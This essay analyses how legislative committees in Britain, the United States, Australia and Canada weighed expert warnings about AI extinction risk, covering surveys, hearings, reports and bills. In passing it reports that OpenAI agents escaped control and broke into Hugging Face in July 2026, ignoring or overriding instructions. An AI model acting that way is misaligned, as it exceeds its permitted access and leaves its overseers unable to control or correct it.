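Critics have objected to how the question was framed, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. People's answers do depend on wording, which gives the objection some force. In the 2024 survey, the median date for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. For automating every occupation, it was 2098. The dates are 56 years apart even though the two events sound nearly the same, and the question about extinction is at least as hard to answer. AI Impacts tries to limit the problem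 by asking about extreme outcomes in several ways. In 2023, the median was 5% or 10% for every version.

### How the survey gets misquoted

Campaigners and reporters often shorten the result before a legislator hears it. Aaron Scher's phrase "kills us all" covers only part of what the survey asked about. Respondents gave one number for both outcomes, so the survey doesn't show how much of the 10% is for extinction alone. A legislator who repeats Scher's phrase will unknowingly misquote the survey.

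Reporters have also confused the median with the mean. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called the 2023 median of 5% the "mean prediction", though the mean was more than three times as high. A minority of very worried respondents pulls the mean up, so a speaker can make the field sound calm by citing the median or alarmed by citing the mean, and both figures would be accurate.

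It is also wrong to attribute the survey's figures to the people building the most powerful systems. According to Portfolio, the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences and in the journals where AI Impacts looks for people to survey. Aguirre's 10% to 20% may still be a fair report of what the builders he has met think. The survey's latest answers predate the 2026 break-ins, so they don't reflect researchers' reactions to them.

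Even an accurate quotation would not give legislators a consensus to rely on. A quarter of the respondents in December 2024 answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concluded that the field "can't agree on anything". That slightly overstates the disagreement, since about three-quarters of the respondents gave at least 1%, a risk most governments would consider alarming for any other technology. But he is right that the experts share no view that a non-expert could adopt.

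The survey shows how unusual the panel of February 2 was. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If three of them had testified, chosen at random, the chance that all three would have been in that group is

0.51³ ≈ 0.13,

or about one in eight. A committee that wanted its witnesses to resemble the field could invite four people: one who puts the risk at 1% or less, one at 25% or more, and two in between. Members would then have to ask why the four disagreed.

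### Different events, the same 10%

The 10% figures refer to different events, but the number comes up so often that legislators may think separate groups of experts have arrived at the same answer.

| Whose 10% | What would happen | By when |
|---|---|---|
| The median researcher in the December 2024 survey | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date |
| Hinton, in September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
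| The median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel | An AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, assuming rapid AI progress by 2030 | 2100 |

The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. A catastrophe on that scale could leave seven billion people alive. Hinton's claim is far more extreme, and he offered it tentatively. He told the BBC that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate" but that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger had given an estimate of more than 10% the same week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A senator who heard both men that week might have taken Hinton's remark as a second estimate,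 though he was saying only that 10% seemed reasonable.

Experts agree even less about which dangers matter most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to choose the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer, followed by power centralization at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Experts who all think AI is dangerous could therefore each warn a legislator about a different danger.

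Language models agreed on 10% much more closely than human experts did. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts survey question. The median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models probably agree because they learned from much of the same text, which may include news stories about the survey, so a legislator would learn little more from consulting ten chatbots than from consulting one.

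## What committee reports gave as their reasons

A committee has to give reasons for what it recommends in a report, while a member asking questions at a hearing doesn't. Reports are therefore the best evidence of which cues lawmakers were willing to say they relied on, but weaker evidence of what persuaded any one member. At Westminster, clerks and advisers usually write the first draft, the chair proposes it, and members negotiate the wording until most can accept it. They tend to leave out reasons and whole subjects that divide them.

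Committees whose witnesses disagreed about extinction sided with one camp, left the question open, or recommended precautions without deciding who was right.

### Siding with the skeptics, for three years

British peers came closest to rejecting warnings of extinction. The opening page of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024) describes people who believe the technology is over-hyped and people who fear machines that will "one day far outstrip our comprehension and, ultimately, control". The peers mostly agreed with the first group. According to Silicon UK, they said that some of the "apocalyptic" warnings were exaggerated.

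In their more careful detailed finding, the peers thought it "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialize within three years and "highly likely" that they would not within the next decade. They hoped concern would fade as people understood the technology better, and told the government to keep watching in the meantime. They considered the separate risk of catastrophe, meaning thousands of British deaths and tens of billions in financial damage, unlikely within three years. They would not rule it out, partly because there were no agreed warning signs of a sudden and uncontrollable jump in dangerous abilities.

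"Highly likely" is less reassuring than it sounds. The government would close a nuclear reactor if engineers said it was "highly likely" not to melt down in the next ten years. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean 80% to 90% and "almost certain" to mean 95% or more. If the peers meant the words in that way, they left a 10% to 20% chance of an existential disaster by early 2034. Hinton's estimate in September 2026 was about 10% within a decade, though he was talking about the death of every human and his decade ends later. A committee known for playing down the danger and a scientist known for warning of it may therefore have had similar numbers in mind. The peers may also have used the words loosely, in which case readers can't tell from the report how large a risk they had in mind.

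The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's conclusion depended heavily on its three-year limit. The committee had set up the inquiry to study where large language models were heading over the next three years, because ministers could act on that. Few of the people who fear extinction expected it by 2027. In early 2026 Krueger put superintelligence about five years away, so he could have accepted the committee's three-year finding without withdrawing any of his warnings. Only the ten-year finding really contradicts those who fear extinction, and the committee stated it less firmly.

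Their other main reason was distraction. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), they thought the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and that, unless it gave more attention to opportunities and near-term risks, Britain would fall behind its competitors, lose influence abroad and depend on foreign companies for a critical technology. This is a good reason to spend less time on a remote danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger is remote, and it would not have persuaded a peer who already thought the danger was close.

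Financial interest was the cue the peers took most seriously. They warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, a danger Marcus had also described to American senators. They wanted more openness about the interests of industry figures who took senior government posts on AI, but accepted that some conflicts of interest are unavoidable if ministers want advisers who know the subject. The peers used their concern about financial interest mainly to argue for a fair market, although a committee that distrusted the companies might have been expected to doubt their reassurances as well as their warnings.

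Members of the House of Lords could still use the report to support their alarm about AI. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, the committee's chair, opened a debate on it in November 2024. Lord Strasburger congratulated her committee and quoted the report's passage on losing control of AI, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI*. He said he was "deeply worried" about the "breakneck pace" of development and the lack of serious regulation almost everywhere.

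The three years end in February 2027. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 happened within that period, but it killed nobody and fell far short of the peers' definition of a catastrophe, so the finding has held up so far. The peers' concern that warning signs could be missed has also held up, since OpenAI took days to notice that its agents had escaped. By giving dates, the committee made a prediction that can be checked, which few of its witnesses did.

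### Leaving the question open

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had considered the subject half a year earlier in its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). The report lists twelve challenges for regulating AI, starting with bias and privacy and ending with the "existential challenge". Digital Health's *AI governance challenges and UK approach analysed in govt report* quotes the description of this last challenge, which begins "Some people think that AI is a major threat to human life". The members wrote that if this was a possibility, governance had to provide "protections for national security".

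The committee had heard a much blunter version of the claim in January 2023, when Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, told it that superhuman AI could "kill everyone". Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at the same university, testified beside him and compared the danger to that of nuclear weapons. Seven months later the committee attributed the idea to "some people". A reader can't tell from that phrase how many people hold the view or what they know about AI, so it is a very weak appeal to agreement.

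The second half of the committee's sentence is just as hard to disagree with, because almost anything is a possibility. Members could have voted for it whatever odds they gave extinction, as with the one-sentence statement of May 2023. This let them avoid a ruling, but it gave ministers no idea how much protection to provide. "National security" is also an odd term for the risk, since it usually means defending a country against its enemies, and a system that escaped human control would threaten every country at once. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, mentioned risks ranging "from personal privacy to national security" when he presented the report, and did not mention extinction.

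The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee finished its inquiry in May 2024 with its last report of that Parliament. *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, its announcement of the report, told the next government that the existing approach was right. Under this approach, each regulator handles AI in its own field, such as medicines, aviation or financial services. This suits most of the twelve challenges, but extinction isn't in any regulator's field. The members also wanted the next government to name AI developers that failed to submit new models to the AI Safety Institute for testing before release. A member could support this without having a view on extinction, since the same tests check whether models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. More than two years later the institute, since renamed the AI Security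 Institute, still depended on companies' cooperation and had no legal powers.

In the United States, two groups of legislators wrote long documents about AI in 2024, and neither decided whether AI poses an extinction risk. That May, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, usually known as the Senate roadmap. To prepare, they had held nine closed forums with experts in late 2023. Schumer's office titled one "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Its guests included Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as well as Martin Casado, a venture capitalist who considers such fears overblown.

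The four senators had therefore heard both sides in one room, which few other legislators had done. The matching section of their roadmap, however, has the milder heading "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". In it, the senators asked the Senate's committees to define artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) with the help of experts, and then to work out how likely it was and how large the risks would be. The four had spent months listening to experts, but they passed the question to colleagues who had mostly heard less. They were much more definite about money, calling for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defense.

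Nobody can tell from the roadmap which arguments the four senators found convincing, because the forums were closed and the senators gave no reasons for leaving the question open. The simplest explanation is that they disagreed. The Senate returned to the question in September 2026 with Hawley's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

A task force of 24 members of the House of Representatives said even less about extinction in its December 2024 report, which runs to more than 250 pages and covers subjects from farming to financial services. The task force did not judge whether AI could end humanity. It recommended an incremental approach, reasoning that AI was changing quickly and Congress could not expect to get everything right at once.

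The task force's two chairs had certainly thought about extinction risk. Ted Lieu, the Democrat, had signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, and by the summer of 2026 his office was arguing for a kill switch on AI models. Jay Obernolte, the Republican, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and has told interviewers that he isn't worried about an army of evil robots. A report that both men could sign was likely to avoid the subject. The task force would probably have said nothing whether all 24 members thought the risk negligible or half of them were terrified, so readers can infer very little about the members' views from its silence.

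### Acting without deciding who is right

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on September 14, 2026. It had opened the inquiry in July 2025 to find out whether British law was good enough to protect people's rights as AI spread. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten public sessions, including one where Mollick and Yampolskiy disagreed about superintelligence.

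The summary of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' report is almost entirely about present harms. The committee describes deepfake sexual images of women and girls, systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and software that flags workers for discipline without good cause. It concentrates on the rights to equality, privacy and a remedy when something goes wrong. Neither the summary nor the committee's press release mentions superintelligence or extinction.

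Yet the members want a new AI bill to prohibit the development of very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, that may be able to evade effective human control, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, a law firm's summary. The details would follow a public consultation. The proposed list of prohibited practices also includes subliminal techniques and software that guesses people's emotions. The ban on developing very powerful systems is the most drastic item on the list, but the press release does not mention it.

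The committee's stated reasons were mostly about how AI systems behave. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* reports that witnesses had told members about language models whose behavior nobody can fully understand or predict, and about cases of disturbing behavior. Members also cited the OpenAI incident of July 2026 as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions. The incident happened after they had finished taking evidence, so they added it while drafting. They chose the one event that outsiders had been able to confirm independently.

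Some of this probably came from Yampolskiy's account of laboratory tests. It could also have come from Iulian Serban of LawZero (an AI safety non-profit that Bengio founded), who testified to the same inquiry. The ban is close to what Yampolskiy wanted, which was for companies to build narrow tools and not superintelligence. But the reasoning owes as much to Mollick. The members claimed only that superintelligence "may" be able to escape control, and Mollick had asked them to heed people more worried than he was, which implied that they could act without settling the argument.

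Human rights lawyers are used to this kind of reasoning. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life after a methane explosion at a rubbish tip near Istanbul killed 39 people. Experts had warned of an explosion two years earlier, and the authorities had done too little. The court held that states have a duty to regulate dangerous activities, and nobody had to show that the explosion had been more likely than not. The comparison is limited because engineers understood how rotting waste produces gas, while AI researchers still dispute whether superintelligence would be uncontrollable.

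The members also rejected the view of an official expert. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, told them that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq. The committee concluded that existing law was not fit for purpose. A regulator has an obvious reason to think its own powers are adequate, but it also knows them better than most of its critics do.

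Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had replaced Lord Alton as chair by the time the report came out. He also introduced a private member's bill, drafted by ControlAI, to stop the development of superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The committee has up to twelve members from both Houses and several parties, so Sobel could not have written his own policy into its report without their consent. But because he chaired the committee and introduced the bill, the committee's recommendation and the bill are not fully separate endorsements of a ban.

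The members wrote that no report could keep pace with AI and that they might return to the subject. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the government had two months to reply to their 20 recommendations. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

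Australian senators reasoned similarly in November 2024, though about catastrophe rather than extinction. Muscat (2024), in *Parliamentary inquiry finds AI could threaten public safety*, reported that the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence thought AI could cause "catastrophic harm" because nobody fully understands its capabilities. The senators recommended a new economy-wide law on high-risk uses of AI, which would automatically treat general-purpose models, including large language models, as high-risk.

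Not understanding how something works is a reason for caution, but by itself it is weak evidence of danger. Doctors have used general anesthetics since the 1840s and still cannot fully explain how they work. Patients accept them because hospitals have given them to an enormous number of people and recorded the results. Nobody has a record like that for AI systems more capable than today's, so the senators had a point. Their argument is stronger for a new model than for one that millions of people have used for a year.

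The companies' conduct at the hearings also counted against them. Tony Sheldon, the Labor senator who chaired the committee, complained that Amazon, Google and Meta had dodged questions about how they used Australians' data. Evasiveness about data is a fair reason to want disclosure rules, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the companies' models could cause a catastrophe.

Australian senators who disagree with a committee can attach their own comments to its report, so more of the disagreement is on record than in Britain or in the House task force. In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds, of the opposition Coalition, called AI governance one of the century's greatest policy challenges but wanted any new framework to leave room for the opportunities. David Pocock, an independent, cited Greg Sadler, chief executive of the Good Ancestors Project, a charity that campaigns on catastrophic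 risks (*Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*). The split was about how much regulation the economy could bear, and none of the three objections depended on whether AI could kill everyone.

The Australian government took sixteen months to reply. By then it had published a national AI plan that relied mainly on existing laws instead of the new act the committee wanted. Its response addressed capturing the opportunity first, then spreading the benefits, then keeping Australians safe (Australian Government, 2026).

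### When precaution still depends on the odds

Precaution looks like a way for a committee to avoid choosing between experts, but it only works if the precaution is worth taking on both sides' figures. Write p for the probability of extinction without a ban, r for the share of that risk the ban would remove, L for the loss if humanity dies out, and C for the benefits that the ban would cost. On a simple comparison of expected losses, the ban is worth having if

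p × r × L > C, which is the same as p > C / (r × L).

Suppose that a worldwide ban on superintelligence would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, because some governments or companies would cheat, and would do a thousandth as much harm as extinction. The ban is then worthwhile if the probability of extinction without it is above 0.001 / 0.1 = 1%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A committee that appeals to precaution therefore still has to decide which group to believe, because it should support the ban on the experts' estimate and oppose it on the superforecasters'.

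If the ban did only a ten-thousandth as much harm as extinction would, the threshold would fall to 0.1%. Both groups' figures are above that, so members could support the ban without knowing which group was right. If a single country banned superintelligence while the leading companies worked elsewhere, and this removed only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold at the original level of harm would rise to 10%, above both medians. The British committee's proposal is probably closer to this case, since the largest developers are American and Chinese. Members could answer that a British ban would also do less harm, as few British companies are trying to build superintelligence, or that it might persuade other countries to follow.

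All of these inputs are invented, and C and L are especially hard to estimate. People who care about future generations will put L much higher, which lowers the threshold, while those who expect superintelligence to cure most diseases will put C much higher. But the formula shows where a committee can use its own judgment. Legislators know more than machine learning researchers about whether other governments would copy a ban or cheat on one. They could have given their judgment on this in their reports, with reasons, instead of leaving readers to guess which figures made a ban seem worthwhile.

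The same formula fits the Lords' position better than the Commons'. The peers thought that p was very small over three years and that distraction would do a lot of harm, which is a coherent argument for doing little about extinction in that time. The Commons committee gave no view on p, what its "protections" would achieve, or what they would cost.

### Canada's committees

Canadian legislators have heard a great deal of evidence on superintelligence. The House of Commons industry committee studied the government's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2023 and 2024 and heard from witnesses including Bengio. The bill died when the government prorogued Parliament in January 2025, before the committee had finished amending it, so members never had to explain in writing how they judged his warnings.

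The Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology has a wide mandate to study AI, including "ethics, privacy and safety", and its final report is due by December 31, 2026. Its terms of reference don't mention extinction, although "safety" is broad enough to include it.

A witness before the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee argued that the rest of the world recovers from the tragedy of a nuclear meltdown, but that people might not get the same chance with smarter-than-human AI. The witness added that the companies themselves admit they won't know how to control such systems. This argument relies on statements the companies made against their own interest, and any report that repeated it would need to explain which companies had said so and what they were asking governments for at the time.

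### The cues in the reports

The table shows which cues each group gave as a reason for its position on the most powerful AI systems. "Rejected" means the group considered a cue and declined to follow it, and "absent" means its position doesn't rest on the cue. The reports mostly relied on arguments about timing, cost or ignorance, and the cues played a smaller part than at the hearings. This may be because a committee would look foolish if it wrote that it believed a witness because he had won a prize, even if that were true.

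| Report, and how its authors handled the split | Standing of witnesses | Financial interest | What AI systems have done | Track record | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Commons science committee, interim report, August 2023: left open | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Used, faintly: "some people think" |
| UK Lords communications committee, February 2024: mostly sided with skeptics | Absent | Used: regulatory capture | Absent | Absent | Rejected: well-known warnings "exaggerated" |
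| US Senate roadmap, May 2024: left open | Used: told committees to consult experts | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Australian Senate committee, November 2024: precaution, on catastrophe | Absent | Used: companies' evasive answers | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| US House task force, December 2024: no verdict | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| UK Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026: precaution | Absent | Absent | Used: the July 2026 break-in and earlier disturbing behavior | Absent | Absent |

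## Did these cues change what lawmakers did?

The reasons a committee gives in its report may be the ones that persuaded its members, or ones they found later to defend a position they already held. Political scientists have tried to find out which is more common in Congress, mostly by studying why committees hold hearings and whom they invite.

### Why committees hold hearings

Scholars used to play down hearings as a source of information because committee members often don't seem persuaded by them. *Information and Congressional Hearings* (Diermeier and Feddersen 1998) presents a mathematical model in which hearings are still useful because they can inform the floor, meaning the full House or Senate. Even a committee with extreme views can give the floor useful information, provided that hearings take up some of its resources and are at least somewhat informative. Other members also learn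 something from the committee's decision to hold a hearing.

For example, a committee might want to regulate AI whatever the facts are. Its statements that AI is dangerous then aren't evidence of danger, because it would make them anyway. But hearings take staff time and can go badly in public, so the committee might hold one 60% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. For a senator who wasn't there, the hearing would have a likelihood ratio of 3, even if nobody on the committee learned anything. The ratio falls toward 1 if the chair can find convincing witnesses whether or not the danger is real, as a chair looking for researchers worried about AI usually can.

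For *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You compiled data on 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018 and sorted them by employer into 18 types. A quarter were federal officials, about 9% came from companies and about 8% from think tanks and universities. In the House, committees discussing a specific bill invited relatively more unions, trade associations and membership groups, while committees without a bill invited relatively more officials, researchers and companies. Ban and colleagues think a committee without a bill is mostly trying to learn, because its chair has no public position to defend yet, while a committee with a bill is gauging support and building a case.

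By that reasoning, the Senate's 2023 AI hearings were a good opportunity for witnesses to change lawmakers' minds. The hearings were not about a specific bill, and most of the witnesses were professors and company executives.

Party politics also affected whom committees invited. When the president's party did not control the House, the share of federal officials among witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points. The share from think tanks and universities rose by two points, a large change for a group that averaged 9.3% of witnesses. Committees seem to seek less expertise from officials who answer to a president of the other party, though a change in House control doesn't make those officials less knowledgeable.

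Ban and colleagues also measured how analytical the testimony was, using political scientist Kevin Esterling's distinction between analytical statements about a policy, which are falsifiable, and personal experience. They counted keywords in House transcripts and found that officials and researchers used the highest proportion of analytical words. A keyword count cannot show whether an analysis is correct, and Bengio and LeCun would probably both score well even though they disagree about extinction risk.

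In *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2004), Esterling argued that Congress is more willing to use research when researchers are fairly sure how a policy would work. But researchers disagree about both the danger of extinction from AI and the remedies. If he is right, we should expect lawmakers to fall back on credibility cues or on what they already thought.

The Office of Technology Assessment studied new technologies for congressional committees and helped them sort through competing expert opinions until House Republicans eliminated its funding in 1995. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had relied on it most with the others, and found that the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities dropped by at least 24% in those two. Losing the office's help seems to have made it harder for the committees to find outside experts, even though they needed them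 more.

These figures don't measure how often chairs invite people who agree with them, because the study recorded witnesses' employers and not their opinions. But a chair has the final say over most invitations, and Ban and colleagues note that committees sometimes choose witnesses to represent one point of view. *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings* models the choice as a trade-off in which a member can gain politically by inviting an advocate. Members often have good reason to pick witnesses who support a position they already hold, so a panel's agreement with its chair is poor evidence that the witnesses persuaded the chair.

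Some committee chairs invite experts to testify about a danger the chairs think is small. *Hearings on the Hill*, by Ban, Park and You, describes how Senator Lamar Alexander called four witnesses about the coronavirus early in the pandemic, while saying he believed most Americans were at low risk.

Members also use hearings to address voters. Park's *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (2023) scored House members' statements from 1997 to 2016 by how strongly they conveyed political messages. According to Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021), she found that members who grandstand more than they did in the previous Congress tend to gain vote share. However, grandstanding and learning can happen together. For *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight*, Eldes, Fong and Lowande asked congressional staff to judge exchanges between members and witnesses, and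 did not find that confrontation crowds out information. Kennedy's questions to Altman in May 2023 were theatrical, but they also got him to tell the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI.

### Blumenthal and Hawley's bills

Blumenthal and Hawley offer the best test of whether testimony changed what lawmakers did, because they ran the 2023 hearings together and then proposed legislation. In June 2023 they introduced a bill to deny AI companies Section 230 protection. That September they published a framework for broader legislation, under which an independent body would license companies that develop powerful general-purpose models.

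Both men distrusted technology companies long before they heard from Altman. Hawley investigated Google as Missouri's attorney general, introduced a bill in 2019 to end automatic Section 230 protection for the largest platforms, and published *The Tyranny of Big Tech* in 2021. That October Blumenthal chaired the hearing at which Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, described the company's internal research, and the next year he co-wrote a bill on children's safety online.

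| Proposal | Had either senator sought something similar before May 2023? | Who asked for it at their hearings? |
|---|---|---|
| Deny AI companies Section 230 protection (June 2023) | Yes, for social media | Nobody needed to: Hawley already wanted it |
| License developers of powerful models (September 2023) | Not prominently | Altman, in May 2023 |
| Have the Energy Department evaluate advanced models before release (AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025) | Not prominently | Amodei had asked for mandatory testing in July 2023, though not by that department |
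| Ban AI companions for minors (GUARD Act, October 2025) | Yes, in Blumenthal's work on children's safety online | Parents, in September 2025 |

Distrust of technology companies explains why the senators wanted to regulate AI, and most of what they proposed on lawsuits and children. Testimony better explains their proposals for licensing and testing, which neither senator had pushed for when trying to regulate social media. Even so, they may have adopted these ideas as a convenient way to restrain companies they already disliked.

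The Risk Evaluation Act shows the clearest influence of extinction warnings. As introduced, it would have the department draw up options for Congress, including nationalization, in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. Senators who only wanted to punish technology companies would have had little reason to plan for superintelligence. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), a hostile article in the libertarian magazine Reason, overstates the department's power by claiming that the act would let it nationalize AI technology if it thought certain disasters were likely enough.

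Their colleagues gave much more support to the GUARD Act, which aimed to protect children. In April 2026, according to Reason, it had 12 cosponsors and was the AI bill most likely to become law. Reason named only Blumenthal as a cosponsor of the Risk Evaluation Act. If the 2023 testimony persuaded other senators that superintelligence was an urgent danger, few of them showed it by cosponsoring that bill.

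In September 2026 the two senators asked Senate leaders for a vote on the Risk Evaluation Act. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their letter, in which they wrote that hacking by rogue AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. They had introduced the bill a year earlier, so they were presumably referring to other people's doubts. They cited the hacking to persuade colleagues, not to explain how they had formed their own views.

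### September 2026

On September 8, Coxon posted that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a select committee. Senator Mark Kelly, also an Arizona Democrat, said Washington "needs to wake up", according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026).

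Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser quoted by Hindustan Times, said this was "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher". That may be true of most members of Congress, even though Bengio, Russell and others had been testifying for three years. Records list only five senators, out of 535 members of Congress, at Bengio's July 2023 hearing.

Coxon's status as a former insider cannot fully explain the response to him. Saunders had also resigned from a leading AI company before he warned senators in September 2024, and Congress barely reacted. But Coxon addressed the public directly and talked about everyone dying, while Saunders spoke to a subcommittee about catastrophic harm. Several of Coxon's colleagues, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him while still working at Anthropic. His posts also came seven weeks after OpenAI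 admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and eight weeks before an election.

Most of the bills that members promoted that week predated the posts. On July 21, Senator Warner introduced a bill on testing AI models, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their kill switch bill two days later. The same day, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On September 3, Sanders and Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican,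 announced a bill on AI agents the day after Coxon's posts, but cited the Hugging Face break-in as their reason.

Ted Cruz is one of the few members who may have changed position. He had opposed making companies get approval before releasing AI models. In September 2026 he called the situation "scary stuff" on television and said he hoped to make progress on a bill with Klobuchar that would have government experts test models for catastrophic risks. Yet he also shared posts questioning whether Coxon, who had raised the alarm, had coordinated with non-profits, and WLRN described the bill as a revival of an earlier one. Cruz may have become more worried about AI without trusting Coxon, or he may have wanted to shape a law he now expected to pass.

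Some lawmakers trusted the warnings less because they were so extreme. A senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker favored a select committee on AI because it could "do that work for me", which would save staff from studying the subject. Delegating the work is a reasonable way to save time if the select committee hears both sides, but the lawmaker would still be relying on the judgment of other novices.

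An industry asking for regulation had seemed to impress Durbin in 2023, but it made Trump suspicious. In a September 14 post, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Each man may have interpreted the request to fit what he already thought.

### What had still not passed

On September 14, Gold and Wu reported that there was "no consensus" in Congress (*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, 2026). The House had four working days left before the election. Speaker Johnson told CNN that emergency legislation would make America lose "the race to China" (*Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, The Straits Times). He suggested that AI companies that wanted to slow down should just do so (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, WYSO, 2026).

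The proposals that had advanced were mostly about other parts of AI policy. Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) reported that the House Science Committee had approved them in July, before Coxon's posts, and that none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act, which dealt with catastrophic risk, was in a different committee and had not had a hearing, though Obernolte hoped for one in November.

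In November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that more than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, but that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select committee to protect their own authority. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. On December 4, AP reported that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law or whether federal rules should override state ones.

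### Other reasons for acting or not acting

Party explains the leaders' behavior fairly well, but individual members' behavior less well. Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, demanded "decisive congressional action immediately", while Johnson backed Trump's resistance to regulation. Many Democrats also had a reason to wait, since they expected to control at least one chamber in January and could then write the law themselves. But Luna and Hawley broke with their leaders, Sanders wanted a ban that many Democrats did not support, and Steve Bannon, a Trump ally, called for restrictions at the same Washington event as Sanders.

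Competition with China gave Johnson and Trump a reason to resist regulation without engaging with the evidence on extinction. A member who thought AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone could still fear that China would build it first, but he would have to explain why winning the race made anyone safer. Johnson mostly didn't explain this, which suggests he thought the risk of extinction was small, though he may just have found China an easier argument to make to voters.

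Voters cared about AI, but not necessarily because of extinction risk. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, which use a lot of electricity and water. Because the poll combined AI with data centers, it doesn't show how many people were thinking about superintelligence, their electricity bills, or their jobs.

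Congress acted more readily on data centers than on AI risk. Johnson planned a House vote on a narrow data center bill the same week he refused emergency action on AI. On November 9, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy permitting bill that included protections for people whose electricity prices might rise. The public was worried about both issues, and members seem to have acted on the one they knew how to address.

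Press attention is the hardest explanation to separate from the others. Coxon's posts spread worldwide, so members heard about them from reporters and constituents as well as from their own staff. A member asked for comment has to say something, and Park's research suggests that a strong statement can win votes. If coverage caused most of the September statements, they should become rarer as coverage fades. Continued work on bills after that would be better evidence of real concern.

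### The slow effects of testimony

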